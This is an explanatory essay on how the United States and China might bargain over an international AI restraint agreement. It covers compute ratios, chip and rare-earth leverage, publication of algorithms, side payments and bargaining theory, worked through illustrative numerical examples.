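# Bargaining over an international AI agreement: side payments, concessions and disputes over terms

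## What the parties could trade, and how a bargain is described

In an international AI agreement, states accept limits on developing or using advanced artificial intelligence. These limits, called restraint here, might cap the computing power used for AI research, delay the release of new systems, or ban some uses. The case for restraint rests on a danger the parties share. AI systems now help build their successors, and progress could outrun anyone's ability to control the systems.

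States that face the same danger from AI give up different things when they agree to limit it. The leader, the state with the most advanced AI (the United States in late 2026), gives up some of an advantage that it values for military and commercial reasons. The trailing state, its closest rival (China), gives up the chance to overtake, and it stays second for good if the limits freeze their current positions. So either state might reject an agreement that would make both safer.

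When an agreement burdens one side more than the other, the usual remedy is for the side with more to gain to give the other something. The possible bargains therefore depend on what each side can offer.

### What each side holds in late 2026

The largest American advantage is in compute, the computing power (mainly from specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI models. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared it with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimated Horinger's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out what was probably inside. They put its computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, a chip from the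 American company Nvidia that is commonly used as a yardstick, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Comparing two sites is a poor way to compare two countries, though. The number that matters in a negotiation is the compute ratio, the leader's total compute divided by the trailing state's, and most estimates of it are lower than 14. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running summary of findings by a research group that tracks AI trends, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7. Dan Wang also puts it at about 7 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay. Parrack (2026) uses a ratio of 9 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*.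 The gap in new production is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Nvidia makes roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei. That figure compares two companies' output and leaves out the foreign chips that China obtains, so it is better evidence of where the ratio is heading than of its current level.

Some of those foreign chips are smuggled in, which makes the ratio hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. If the rest of China's stock stays fixed, a ratio of 9 at the median becomes about 11 at the low end of that range and about 6 at the high end. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that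 Chinese laboratories also use computers in other countries. A count of chips by country would miss those. An agreement that specified a compute ratio would need much more accurate estimates.

The gap between the models themselves is smaller. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, Parrack at a few months, and Chan at "several months or more". Test scores can make it look smaller still. Futurism reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index found the best American model just 2.7% ahead in the Arena rankings in March 2026. But a leaderboard percentage doesn't convert into months, and a figure from March is already old in this field. Wang's estimate is the most recent of the three and probably the best one to use.

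China can be only months behind with a seventh or a ninth of the compute partly because of algorithms, the methods and training recipes that determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Chan describes Chinese developers turning to efficiency largely out of necessity, for example with models that activate only a fraction of their parts for each piece of text. Another reason is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) attributes much of China's progress to distillation and evasion of export controls, alongside Chinese talent. Anthropic, a leading American developer, competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls on them, so its weighting deserves some caution. Chan thinks distillation is a serious problem but an incomplete explanation, because American researchers recognise genuine innovations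 in Chinese laboratories' papers.

What each side could offer depends partly on what it has already published. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, notes that China's leading laboratories have, with some exceptions, openly published details of their models. Most top American models are closed. The United States, as the leader, could therefore still offer to reveal its methods as a concession, whereas China has already published many of its own. China's openness may be declining, as Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

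China most obviously lacks chip-making equipment. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the first Trump administration blocked their sale to China. Chinese factories instead use an older generation of machines and expose each layer several times, which, Chan explains, ruins more chips and raises the cost of each good one. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years off. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in usable memory equal to ten times its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

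The United States could not hand over all of this by itself. ASML is Dutch, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in AI data centres. An American offer of equipment or manufacturing capacity would need the consent of governments that might not be part of the negotiations, and those governments could ask for something in return.

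China's strongest material bargaining asset is its supply of rare earths, a group of metals needed to make chips. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, puts China's share of the rare earths needed for semiconductors at about 90% and says that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China. A promise of steady supply would be valuable to the leader, since its compute advantage depends on making ever more chips. The dependence is mutual, but China's is greater. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

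The parties could also trade access to China's market for AI chips. Nvidia had 90% or more of that market before 2023. By 2025, according to figures Chan cites, Chinese suppliers held 41%. Beijing could offer to let American firms sell more chips in China, and Washington could offer to permit the exports. These concessions are odd to value because both concern the same shipments, which would earn money for American industry but lower the ratio of American to Chinese compute. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

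The idea of bargaining with such exports dates back to at least 2024. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) described three groups of American officials and analysts. One wanted to keep AI technology within a small club of allies, another wanted to sell it widely, and a middle group wanted to use it as a "bargaining tool" to win political and technological concessions from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It is harder to say whether the same approach can work with China, and the talks between Washington and Beijing from 2024 to 2026 offer only some evidence.

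### Why algorithms can be copied and chips cannot

An algorithm is information, so once a laboratory publishes one, anyone with competent engineers can use it, and the laboratory that invented it still has it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, devised a method that lets a model select which earlier words to attend to with less computation, and Chan reports that other Chinese laboratories, such as Z.ai, have since adopted it. Secrecy slows copying but does not reliably prevent it. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American research lead "overnight" by stealing models or methods, because American laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a determined state.

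A chip can run in only one data centre at a time. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) explains that each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and that demand exceeds supply. Data centres also take time to build. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records that workers were clearing land in October 2023 and that the first AI building was running in June 2025. By August 2026 three buildings were in operation, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers and a capital cost of about $6.4 billion. This gave China, the trailing state, one-fourteenth the capacity of Colossus 2. A stolen blueprint would not have shortened the work much, because China's difficulty is making chips in quantity.

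The two assets also interact. Anthropic describes algorithmic improvements as a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it. Suppose the leader has nine times as many chips as the trailing state and methods that get twice as much out of each one. Its effective advantage is 18 to 1. If it publishes the methods, the trailing state gets twice as much out of its chips while the leader's output stays the same. The advantage falls to 9 to 1, so the leader has made a real concession but is still well ahead.

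How far ahead the United States stays depends on how it uses its chips. Parrack notes that with models of equal quality, it could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China then put half of its compute into research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for AI workers (8.5 units to 0.5, counting China's total as one unit). More compute also helps researchers find the next method sooner, though with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. The trailing state therefore has reason to value a standing duty to publish more than a single publication, because the leader could use its compute to open a new gap.

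If China can copy American methods anyway, by theft or distillation, it has less reason to offer anything in return for their publication. Publication would still give China the methods faster and with more certainty, along with details that model outputs do not reveal. This has some value, but nobody has estimated how much.

### The terms of a bargain

The terms used here come from the study of bargaining, and the sale of a used car can illustrate them. Ana owns a car that Ben wants to buy. If she doesn't sell it, she will keep driving it, which is worth $6,000 to her. Ben can buy the same model from a dealer for $8,000. These two fallbacks make up the disagreement point, which is what each side expects to get without an agreement. A side's reservation value is the least it will accept, which equals its value at the disagreement point. Ana will therefore accept no less than $6,000, and Ben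 will pay no more than $8,000.

Every price in between belongs to the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no agreement. A party meets the participation condition if it values the agreement at least as much as its reservation value. Ana and Ben both meet it at $6,500, where she gains $500 and he gains $1,500. They also meet it at $7,500, but then she gains $1,500 and he gains $500.

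Suppose next that Ana's brother has to sign the papers, and that he borrows the car at weekends, which is worth $400 to him. The sale gives him nothing, so he refuses. Ana then sells the car for $7,000 and gives him $500 from the sale, so he signs. He ends up $100 better off, and she keeps $6,500. The $500 is a side payment, which means money, goods, technology or access given to a party so that it accepts a deal it would otherwise refuse.

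Suppose now that there is no brother and that the car is worth $8,300 to Ana. No price will work, because Ben can pay the dealer $8,000. But Ana also has a roof box that she would sell for $100, and Ben was about to spend $600 on one. She needs $8,400 for the car and box together, and he will pay up to $8,600, so they could agree on any price in that $200 range. This is a package deal, also called issue linkage: an agreement that joins several issues, so that a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. It works only because Ben values the box more than Ana does. The leader's algorithms might play the same role as the roof box, if the recipient's gain from them exceeds the leader's loss by enough to close the gap on the other issues.

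Ben can look up the dealer's price, but the disagreement point for an AI agreement is a forecast of how the competition would go without one, and informed people disagree even on whose position would improve. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls, and that a large lead would help them obtain favourable terms. Such a lead would worsen China's fallback and improve America's. It could also shrink the bargaining range, because a leader that expects to win comfortably asks for more before it will stop. Chan expects export controls to slow China in the near term but perhaps to speed up its chip industry in the longer run, in which case China's fallback would improve with waiting. Production forecasts support the first view for the next two years, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's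 output to fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

Even when a bargaining range exists, the parties still have to choose a deal within it. Ana and Ben could agree that a sale makes sense and still fail to make one because they can't settle on $6,500 or $7,500. The discussion here covers whether a range exists and which deal within it the parties choose. Whether they will keep the deal is a separate question, with its own large literature on inspection and enforcement, and it comes up here only where it changes the terms. For example, a state can stop shipping chips if the other side cheats, but it cannot take back an algorithm it has published. A leader that doubts its rival's word may therefore want to publish last, publish in instalments, or be paid more for going first.

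## Theory: how a package of concessions can satisfy both sides

Two governments that care about different issues can trade concessions, much as Ana and Ben could agree once they added the roof box to the car. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) took this idea from the ordinary economics of exchange. No single issue has to benefit both sides on its own.

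Tollison and Willett proposed mutual interest as an additional reason for linking issues. Most of the well-known cases at the time seemed to have a less friendly motive, with countries that were strong in one area trying to use that strength in others. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, analyzed both possibilities by treating the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create or widen a bargaining range, but it can also shrink or destroy the range, or give one-sided gains to the stronger party. Whether linkage helps therefore depends on how much each side values each item.

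### A worked example

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They give each side's gain or loss compared with having no deal, so the disagreement point is zero for both. (Models of AI races are one way to work out where such values might come from.) Three items are on the table:

- Restraint is worth −2 to the leader, which gives up part of its advantage, and +2 to the trailing state.
- Fixing the compute ratio is worth +4 to the leader, which can then count on keeping its advantage in chips, and −3 to the trailing state, which gives up the hope of catching up.
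- Publishing algorithms costs the leader only 1, because it can go on using whatever it publishes, and is worth +3 to the trailing state.

If the values simply add up, the possible deals look like this:

| Terms | Leader | Trailing state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | −2 | +2 | Leader refuses |
| Compute ratio | +4 | −3 | Trailing state refuses |
| Algorithms | −1 | +3 | Leader refuses |
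| Restraint and compute ratio | +2 | −1 | Trailing state refuses |
| Restraint and algorithms | −3 | +5 | Leader refuses |
| Compute ratio and algorithms | +3 | 0 | Trailing state breaks even |
| All three | +1 | +2 | Both accept |

If negotiators took the items one at a time and dropped whatever either side rejected, they would drop all three. Both sides accept the full package because each judges it as a whole. Trade negotiators have used this method on a large scale. In *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of the economic theory, Conconi (2018) notes that countries in the Uruguay Round had to accept most of its agreements as a whole. Those talks created the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the agreements covered patents and copyright as well as tariffs.

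Restraint adds nothing to the combined total in this example, because the trailing state gains exactly what the leader loses. That assumption is pessimistic if the shared danger is serious. Suppose both sides become more worried about AI and each values restraint 1 point higher. The full package is then worth +2 to the leader and +3 to the trailing state. Restraint alone is worth −1 to the leader and +3 to the trailing state, so the leader still refuses it. Greater worry about AI therefore widens the bargaining range for the package well before it makes restraint acceptable on its own.

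The items also have to take effect together. Conconi describes a model by Copeland (2000) in which countries first make a binding free trade deal and then negotiate over pollution. The trade deal indirectly commits the country that exports pollution-intensive goods to pollute more, which strengthens its threat in the second round. The importing country would therefore rather negotiate both issues at once. A trailing state has a similar reason to refuse a binding compute ratio as a first step. It would have accepted its loss of 3, and the leader would already have secured its gain of 4 and have no reason to publish anything.

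### When the values do not add up

Adding up the columns assumes that each item is worth the same whatever else is in the deal. That's doubtful here, because better algorithms multiply the compute a state already has. Suppose the trailing state would have three units of compute without an agreement, and that a published method doubles what each unit can do. The method then adds the equivalent of three units. If the agreement caps the state at one unit, the same method adds only one. The value of publication falls from 3 to 1, and the trailing state's total becomes 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. The state gains nothing from the deal, and it would refuse if publication were worth any less than 1.

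The value might not fall that far, though. The calculation assumes that a state's benefit rises in proportion to its effective compute. If each doubling is instead worth the same however much compute a state has, the method is worth as much with one unit as with three, and the trailing state still gets its 3. A state that cannot add chips might even want better methods more, because they are its main remaining way to improve. But restraint might ban the training runs the methods were designed for. If the leader publishes ways to run permitted models with less compute, those would probably keep their value under an agreement, whereas a recipe for training a model above the legal size would lose most of it.

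The leader's valuation could change too. Publishing its methods might help a rival overtake it if the compute ratio isn't fixed, but at a fixed ratio of 9, a rival with all the same methods still has only a ninth of the compute, so publishing is less dangerous. If the leader's loss from publishing drops from 1 to 0.5 while the trailing state's gain drops from 3 to 1, the package gives the leader +1.5 and the trailing state 0. The leader can then give up more than before, but it needs some other way to compensate the trailing state.

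Dropping this assumption also matters for enforcement, where theorists reach different answers. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linkage makes cooperation easier when the issues are substitutes and harder when they are complements. Yet in a model by Limão (2005), which Conconi summarises, linking trade and environmental policies that are complements can strengthen cooperation on both, provided that cross-border pollution is serious and protectionist lobbies are weak. Applying either result to compute and algorithms without modelling them directly would be risky.

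### Where in the range the deal falls

With the original values, the package gives (+1, +2), a total of 3. If value is transferable, meaning that either side can hand part of its gain to the other without loss, then any division of the 3 that leaves both sides above zero is in the bargaining range. Something else must determine which division the sides choose.

The best-known rule comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If the leader gets *x*, the trailing state gets 3 − *x*, and the product *x*(3 − *x*) is largest when *x* = 1.5. The product is then 2.25, compared with 2 for the package as it stands. The trailing state therefore pays the leader 0.5. The payment goes to the stronger state because this particular package gives the weaker one the larger gain.

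The product looks arbitrary until one sees what it follows from. Nash set out four conditions:

1. No other available deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
2. If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
3. Changing the units in which one side measures its gains does not change the deal.
4. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal either.

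Only the product rule meets all four. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) also derived a solution by modelling the negotiation itself as a game in which each player acts for itself.

The four conditions sound more like the principles of a fair arbitrator than the habits of rival governments. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), which uses bargaining theory to study how AI companies share revenue, describes all such solutions as normative. It also considers others, including one that maximises the sum of the gains and one that maximises the gain of whoever does worst. In the example, every division adds up to 3, so all of them satisfy the first equally, while the second gives each side 1.5. The paper's model also shows why a weaker party gets a share. A company that specialises a general AI model for one industry can demand part of the revenue because it could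 refuse the deal, even if its costs are very different from its partner's.

Under the Nash rule with transferable value, each side receives its fallback plus half of what is left. If the leader's fallback improves from 0 to 1, only 2 remains to be shared, and the leader ends up with 2 and the trailing state with 1. Each point a state adds to its fallback gains it half a point in the final deal, so both states have a reason to race before they negotiate. *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points* derives a family of rules for two-issue negotiations that also reward a player for improving its bargaining power on each issue.

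Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, from 1982, starts from the haggling. One side proposes a division. The other accepts, or refuses and makes its own proposal in the next round, and so on. Delay is costly, because each side values a deal in the next round at only a fraction of the same deal today. Call that fraction *l* for the leader and *t* for the trailing state, so a higher number means more patience. Suppose the leader goes first. It has to offer the trailing state just as much as that state could get by refusing and waiting. If *x* is the leader's share when it proposes and *y* is the trailing state's share when it proposes, then:

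1 − *x* = *ty* and 1 − *y* = *lx*, which gives *x* = (1 − *t*) / (1 − *lt*).

If both fractions are 0.9, the leader gets about 53% of the total, or 1.58 out of 3, slightly more than half because it goes first. If the trailing state's fraction is 0.8 instead, the leader gets 71%, or 2.14. If the leader is the less patient side, with a fraction of 0.8 to the trailing state's 0.9, its share falls to 36%, or 1.07, which is close to what the package gives it without any payment. When both sides are equally patient and the rounds are very short, the advantage of going first disappears and the result approaches Nash's even split.

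It isn't obvious which state is more patient in 2026. Huawei's output is likely to shrink relative to Nvidia's until 2028, so China has some reason to settle early. But the leading state loses from delay if the danger from AI is growing, and a government that wants something to sign before an election will accept less. Both methods also assume that each side knows the other's values and cares about its own gain rather than how that gain compares with the other side's. Either assumption may not hold between rivals.

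### Paying in money and paying in kind

The Nash rule would move 0.5 to the leader, most simply through a cash payment from the trailing state. Without cash, the parties have to adjust the terms. Suppose that half of an item is worth half as much. If the leader publishes only half of its algorithms, it saves 0.5, but the trailing state loses 1.5. The leader then gains 1.5 and the trailing state gains 0.5, which reduces the total gain by a third.

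Loosening restraint by a quarter would work better for the two of them. The leader gains back 0.5 and the trailing state loses 0.5, so each ends up with 1.5, just as with cash. But other countries would face more danger from AI and have no say in the decision. A leader strong enough to dictate terms might go further and drop restraint entirely, since the other two items give it 3 and leave the trailing state no worse off than without a deal. Conconi describes a similar effect on outsiders in trade. In a model by Limão (2007), a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for cooperation on matters such as labour standards. The offer is worth more when other countries pay high tariffs, so the large country has a reason to raise them.

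In *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay prove that when states can make side payments, power affects the payment but not the policy. In their model, one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that consists of a policy and a payment. If payments are impossible, the proposer pushes the policy in its own favour until the other state is indifferent between signing and refusing, so the policy depends on who is powerful. If payments are possible, the proposer does better to choose the policy with the largest joint benefit and take its advantage in money. For an AI agreement, this would mean that payments would keep restraint from being bargained away, as long as restraint has some joint benefit.

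The result assumes that both states value money in the same way and that neither runs out of it. These assumptions fit AI poorly. A government that believed AI would decide the balance of power might reject any sum its rival could afford, and a state that receives cash could spend it on whatever the agreement leaves unregulated. Kennard and colleagues also find that if a state's fallback is known only to that state, allowing payments can make bargaining more likely to fail.

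Their main example is a real payment from the United States to Brazil. In 2008 the WTO ruled that American cotton subsidies broke trade rules and harmed Brazilian exporters. The United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. Kennard and colleagues see this as bargaining working as the theory predicts, though they note that trade experts criticised the deal heavily. The money settled the dispute between the two governments, but cotton farmers in other countries still had to compete with subsidised American cotton.

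Cash could also save the deal if capped compute makes publication less valuable to the trailing state. Suppose publication is worth only 0.5 to that state, so that the full package gives (+1, −0.5). The leader could add a payment of between 0.5 and 1, and both would gain. The leader would do even better not to publish its algorithms, since publishing lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the trailing state's by only 0.5. Restraint and the compute ratio alone give (+2, −1), and a payment of 1.5 would then leave each side with 0.5.

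At the original values, giving the trailing state a benefit of 3 would cost the leader 3 in cash but only 1 through publication. In general, a concession in kind is better than money when it is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. This condition is more plausible for algorithms, which the giver can still use after sharing them, than for chips.

Governments seldom pay each other in cash for policy concessions, as Conconi observes. Willett (1980) argued in *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations* that where direct payments are not feasible, governments can reach more agreements by linking issues whose gains and losses offset each other. In *Trade and Environment*, Abrego, Perroni and colleagues (1997) used a model to compare ways to persuade developing countries to protect the environment. They concluded that linking the environment to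 trade might be better than negotiating on the environment alone, but that negotiated compensation would be better still.

### Whether paying for consent invites threats

A state that expects payment for its consent has a reason to look as if it might refuse, and perhaps to make refusal more frightening. Suppose the trailing state prepares a crash programme that, if talks failed, would lower the leader's fallback to −1 and its own to −0.4. Dividing the 3 by the Nash rule as before now gives the trailing state 1.8 instead of 1.5, and it never has to carry out the programme. Any threat that would hurt the other side more than the side making it increases the threatening side's share in this way, and the leader can use such threats too.

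Some threats use an unrelated issue. Conconi's survey uses the term "participation linkage" for sanctions in one area that are meant to make a country join an agreement in another. Suppose the leader offers only restraint and the compute ratio, which are worth −1 to the trailing state, and threatens to impose chip controls, worth −2, if it refuses. The trailing state signs because −1 is better than −2. Both sides prefer the deal to refusal, but the trailing state is worse off than before the threat. Tollison and Willett distinguished this kind of linkage from exchange in the mutual interest. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether both sides gain compared with their positions before any threats.

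One reply is that a threat changes the bargain only if the other side believes it, and a government that threatens to pursue a programme against its own interests is often bluffing. This reply is weaker for AI, because the usual threat is to build more powerful systems faster, which many governments want to do anyway.

Negotiators can also set a baseline by tying payments to the chips and programmes a state had on a fixed past date, so that anything it builds afterwards earns nothing extra. That would remove much of the incentive to build more for a larger payment, although a state that expects talks could still build up before anyone chooses the date. Paying in instalments, each conditional on continued restraint, would at least stop a state from collecting the full amount and then repeating the threat.

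People also disagree about what counts as extortion. Brazil had a ruling that the American subsidies were illegal, so the payment it received looked like compensation. No court has decided whether a state has a right to develop advanced AI, or whether its rivals have a right to be free of the risk. One government may see a payment as fair compensation for giving up a legitimate advantage, while the other sees it as a reward for making threats. They could agree on the size of the payment and still be unable to defend it at home.

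Payment can still be worthwhile. In the crash programme example, the leader gets 1.2, which is better than no deal. The larger problems are what states spend on building up threats and the lesson other countries might draw from seeing those threats rewarded.

### Whether more issues bring more opponents

Each item in a package also affects people who had no stake in the others. A limit on training runs affects AI laboratories, and publication takes away trade secrets they paid to develop. A fixed compute ratio affects chipmakers, and an offer of Dutch lithography machines would bring in the Dutch government. Any of these parties might be able to block the agreement, in which case the deal has to meet that party's participation condition as well.

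Willett warned against treating nations as single rational actors for this reason. He also noted that the long negotiations on the law of the sea were so complex that governments struggled to monitor their own delegates. As a result, some delegates who had become personally committed to a treaty seem to have offered concessions without authority. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* identifies another drawback when many countries take part. Linking a shared problem, such as pollution, to a second issue may bring more countries into cooperation on the first but drive some away from cooperation on the second.

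A government can win over some opponents at home by compensating them, much as Ana paid her brother to sign the papers for her car. Suppose the leader's loss of 1 from publication consists of a loss of 3 for its laboratories and a gain of 2 for everyone else in the country, who get cheaper AI. Over the whole package, the laboratories lose 3 and everyone else gains 4. The government could tax the winners to pay the laboratories 3, which would still leave the winners with a gain of 1. The package's total gain of 3 already counts the laboratories' loss, so compensating them does not reduce it. Any further claims, such as those of foreign governments, must come out of the 3, and if they add up to more than that, no bargaining range is left.

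Adding issues can also win supporters. A chipmaker has no commercial reason to lobby for restraint alone, but it may lobby hard for a package that lets it sell more chips abroad. Negotiators can also keep the list of issues short. Willett argued that because negotiation is costly, governments should concentrate on the issues with the best ratio of benefits to costs. In the example, that would mean adding only items that one side values much more than the other. Conconi adds that the costs of linkage rise with the number of countries as well as the number of issues, which helps to explain why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. Linkage should therefore cost less in a bargain mainly between two states.

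Some historical evidence suggests that linkage helps on balance. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Earlier work had relied on a few case studies. Poast collected data on failed negotiations as well as successful ones, which makes his evidence better than a list of successful treaties would be. He compared similar cases with and without an offer of trade concessions, and found that such offers substantially raised the chance of agreement. But these states were considering an alliance, and they had less reason to fear each other's gains than the United States and China do.

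## Theory: why two sides that would both gain may not settle the terms

Two governments can fail to sign an agreement that would benefit both. Nash's and Rubinstein's bargaining models each give a single division of the joint gain, but they assume that each side knows how much the other values the possible terms and that a signed deal will hold. Governments negotiating over AI can't count on either condition, and even if they could, they might not agree on one division.

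### Many acceptable deals and no obvious one

A deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other available deal would benefit one side without hurting the other. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner examined how governments allocate radio frequencies and regulate broadcasting, telephone links and satellites. These governments rarely missed deals that would have benefited everyone. They disagreed over which point on the frontier to choose, and Krasner explains the outcomes by their interests and relative power. No state could settle the allocation of radio frequencies alone, so governments created joint rules. They created none for satellite observation of other countries' territory, where power was lopsided and they shared no basic principles. With advanced AI, no state can remove the shared danger alone, as with radio frequencies, but one state is well ahead, as with satellite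 observation.

Suppose the leader would accept any compute ratio of 5 or more, and the trailing state any ratio of 9 or less. If the leader insists on 8, the trailing state knows the leader would take 7 rather than lose the deal. If the trailing state holds out for 6, the leader knows the trailing state would also accept a higher ratio rather than lose the deal. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described such a range as having no resting place, because at any point in it at least one side would be willing to retreat, and the other side knows this.

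Round numbers can make a bargaining position easier to hold. Schelling doubted that anyone could commit firmly to a wage of $2.07½, whereas a negotiator might hold at $2.00, or at a figure based on a principle such as matching the cost of living. In an AI agreement, negotiators might similarly hold at a compute ratio of 10 to 1, at parity, or at the ratio that exists on the day of signing. But each side will favour the principle that suits it. Equal compute per person, for example, would entitle China to about four times as many chips as the United States. The two sides would also find it hard to agree on the existing ratio because of uncertainty over smuggled chips. Earlier negotiators had similar difficulties over battleships and nuclear inspections.

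A negotiator can also try to set the point where bargaining stops by making a commitment not to go past it. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Governments do something similar when they stir up public opinion against any concession. The tactic favors whichever side commits first, as long as the other side can see the commitment. But both sides may use it at once. If the leader publicly rules out any ratio below 8 and the trailing state rules out any above 6, no ratio is left that both can accept, even though both would earlier have accepted anything from 5 to 9.

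Adding new items to the deal can help undo the damage done by public commitments. In Schelling's example, a negotiator who has staked his reputation on a wage can accept fringe benefits instead, as long as nobody can convert them into a wage figure. A package deal on AI works the same way. A leader who had promised never to go below 8 could accept 7 together with a longer period of restraint, and describe the whole package as better than 8 alone. But if the other side can see this way out, a government that relies on tough public positions will find it harder to make them convincing.

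### Private information

Even a side that is willing to compromise may not know how much to offer. Suppose the joint gain is again 3 and the leader can make only one, final offer. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the trailing state would accept 0.5 and a 30% chance that it needs 1.5. An offer of 1.5 is certain to succeed and leaves the leader with 1.5. An offer of 0.5 leaves it with 2.5 if the trailing state accepts, which is worth 1.75 on average. The leader therefore makes the lower offer and runs a 30% risk of losing a deal that would have benefited both. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return.

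The trailing state could say it needs 1.5, but it would have a reason to say so even if 0.5 were enough. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this problem to explain why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the damage of war. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They have a lot to hide in AI, including unreleased models and smuggled chips. A state also has a reason to exaggerate its losses, either to receive more compensation or to avoid compensating others.

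Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no procedure, even one designed to draw out honest answers, can make every worthwhile sale happen when each side knows only its own value for the item and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. The result assumes that both sides take part willingly and that nobody else puts in money.

For example, suppose the trailing state wants to buy a set of the leader's methods. Selling them would cost the leader anything from $0 to $100 billion, and they are worth anything from $0 to $100 billion to the trailing state, with every figure equally likely. Each side writes down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $25 billion, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus about $8.3 billion. A leader with a cost of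 $45 billion asks for $55 billion, and a trailing state with a value of $60 billion offers about $48 billion. They don't trade, although any price between $45 billion and $60 billion would have left both better off.

In this equilibrium, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least a quarter of the range, here $25 billion. They miss 7 in every 16 worthwhile deals, but because those deals are the least valuable, the two sides still obtain about 84% (27/32) of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average when all values are equally likely.

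It is expensive to give both sides a reason to be honest. The buyer will state its true value if its statement cannot raise the price, for example because it pays whatever cost the seller reports. The seller will state its true cost if it likewise receives whatever value the buyer reports. If the cost is $45 billion and the value is $60 billion, the buyer would pay $45 billion and the seller would receive $60 billion. An outsider would have to contribute the other $15 billion, which is the whole gain from the sale. Other countries might pay this subsidy for an AI agreement, since they would be safer too. But they would first have to negotiate how much each contributes, and each would have a reason to understate what the agreement was worth to it.

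The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that parties who dislike risk, and whose willingness to pay depends on their wealth, can sometimes make every worthwhile trade despite their private information. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) extends the theorem to several assets. When each side owns a different asset, each is both a buyer and a seller, and having more to trade does not by itself remove the difficulty. The prospects for trade are better if the assets are complements, meaning they are worth more together than separately. Chips and algorithms are complements, which is mildly encouraging. However, Figueroa's traders give up the assets they sell, whereas a leader that publishes its methods still has them.

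Reducing what each side can hide is a more direct remedy. Schelling pointed out that it is easier to prove a true claim than a false one, as when a firm opens its audited books. Inspectors could similarly verify how many chips a state has. But they could not measure how badly its government wants a deal, which affects the terms at least as much.

### Offering a payment and asking for one

When values are private, it also matters who proposes the payment and who receives it. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2026) models two rivals about to enter a contest in which both spend effort but only one wins the prize, which is a fair description of a race. Before the contest starts, one rival can offer to pay the other to stay out. In a separate version, the same rival instead asks to be paid to stay out itself.

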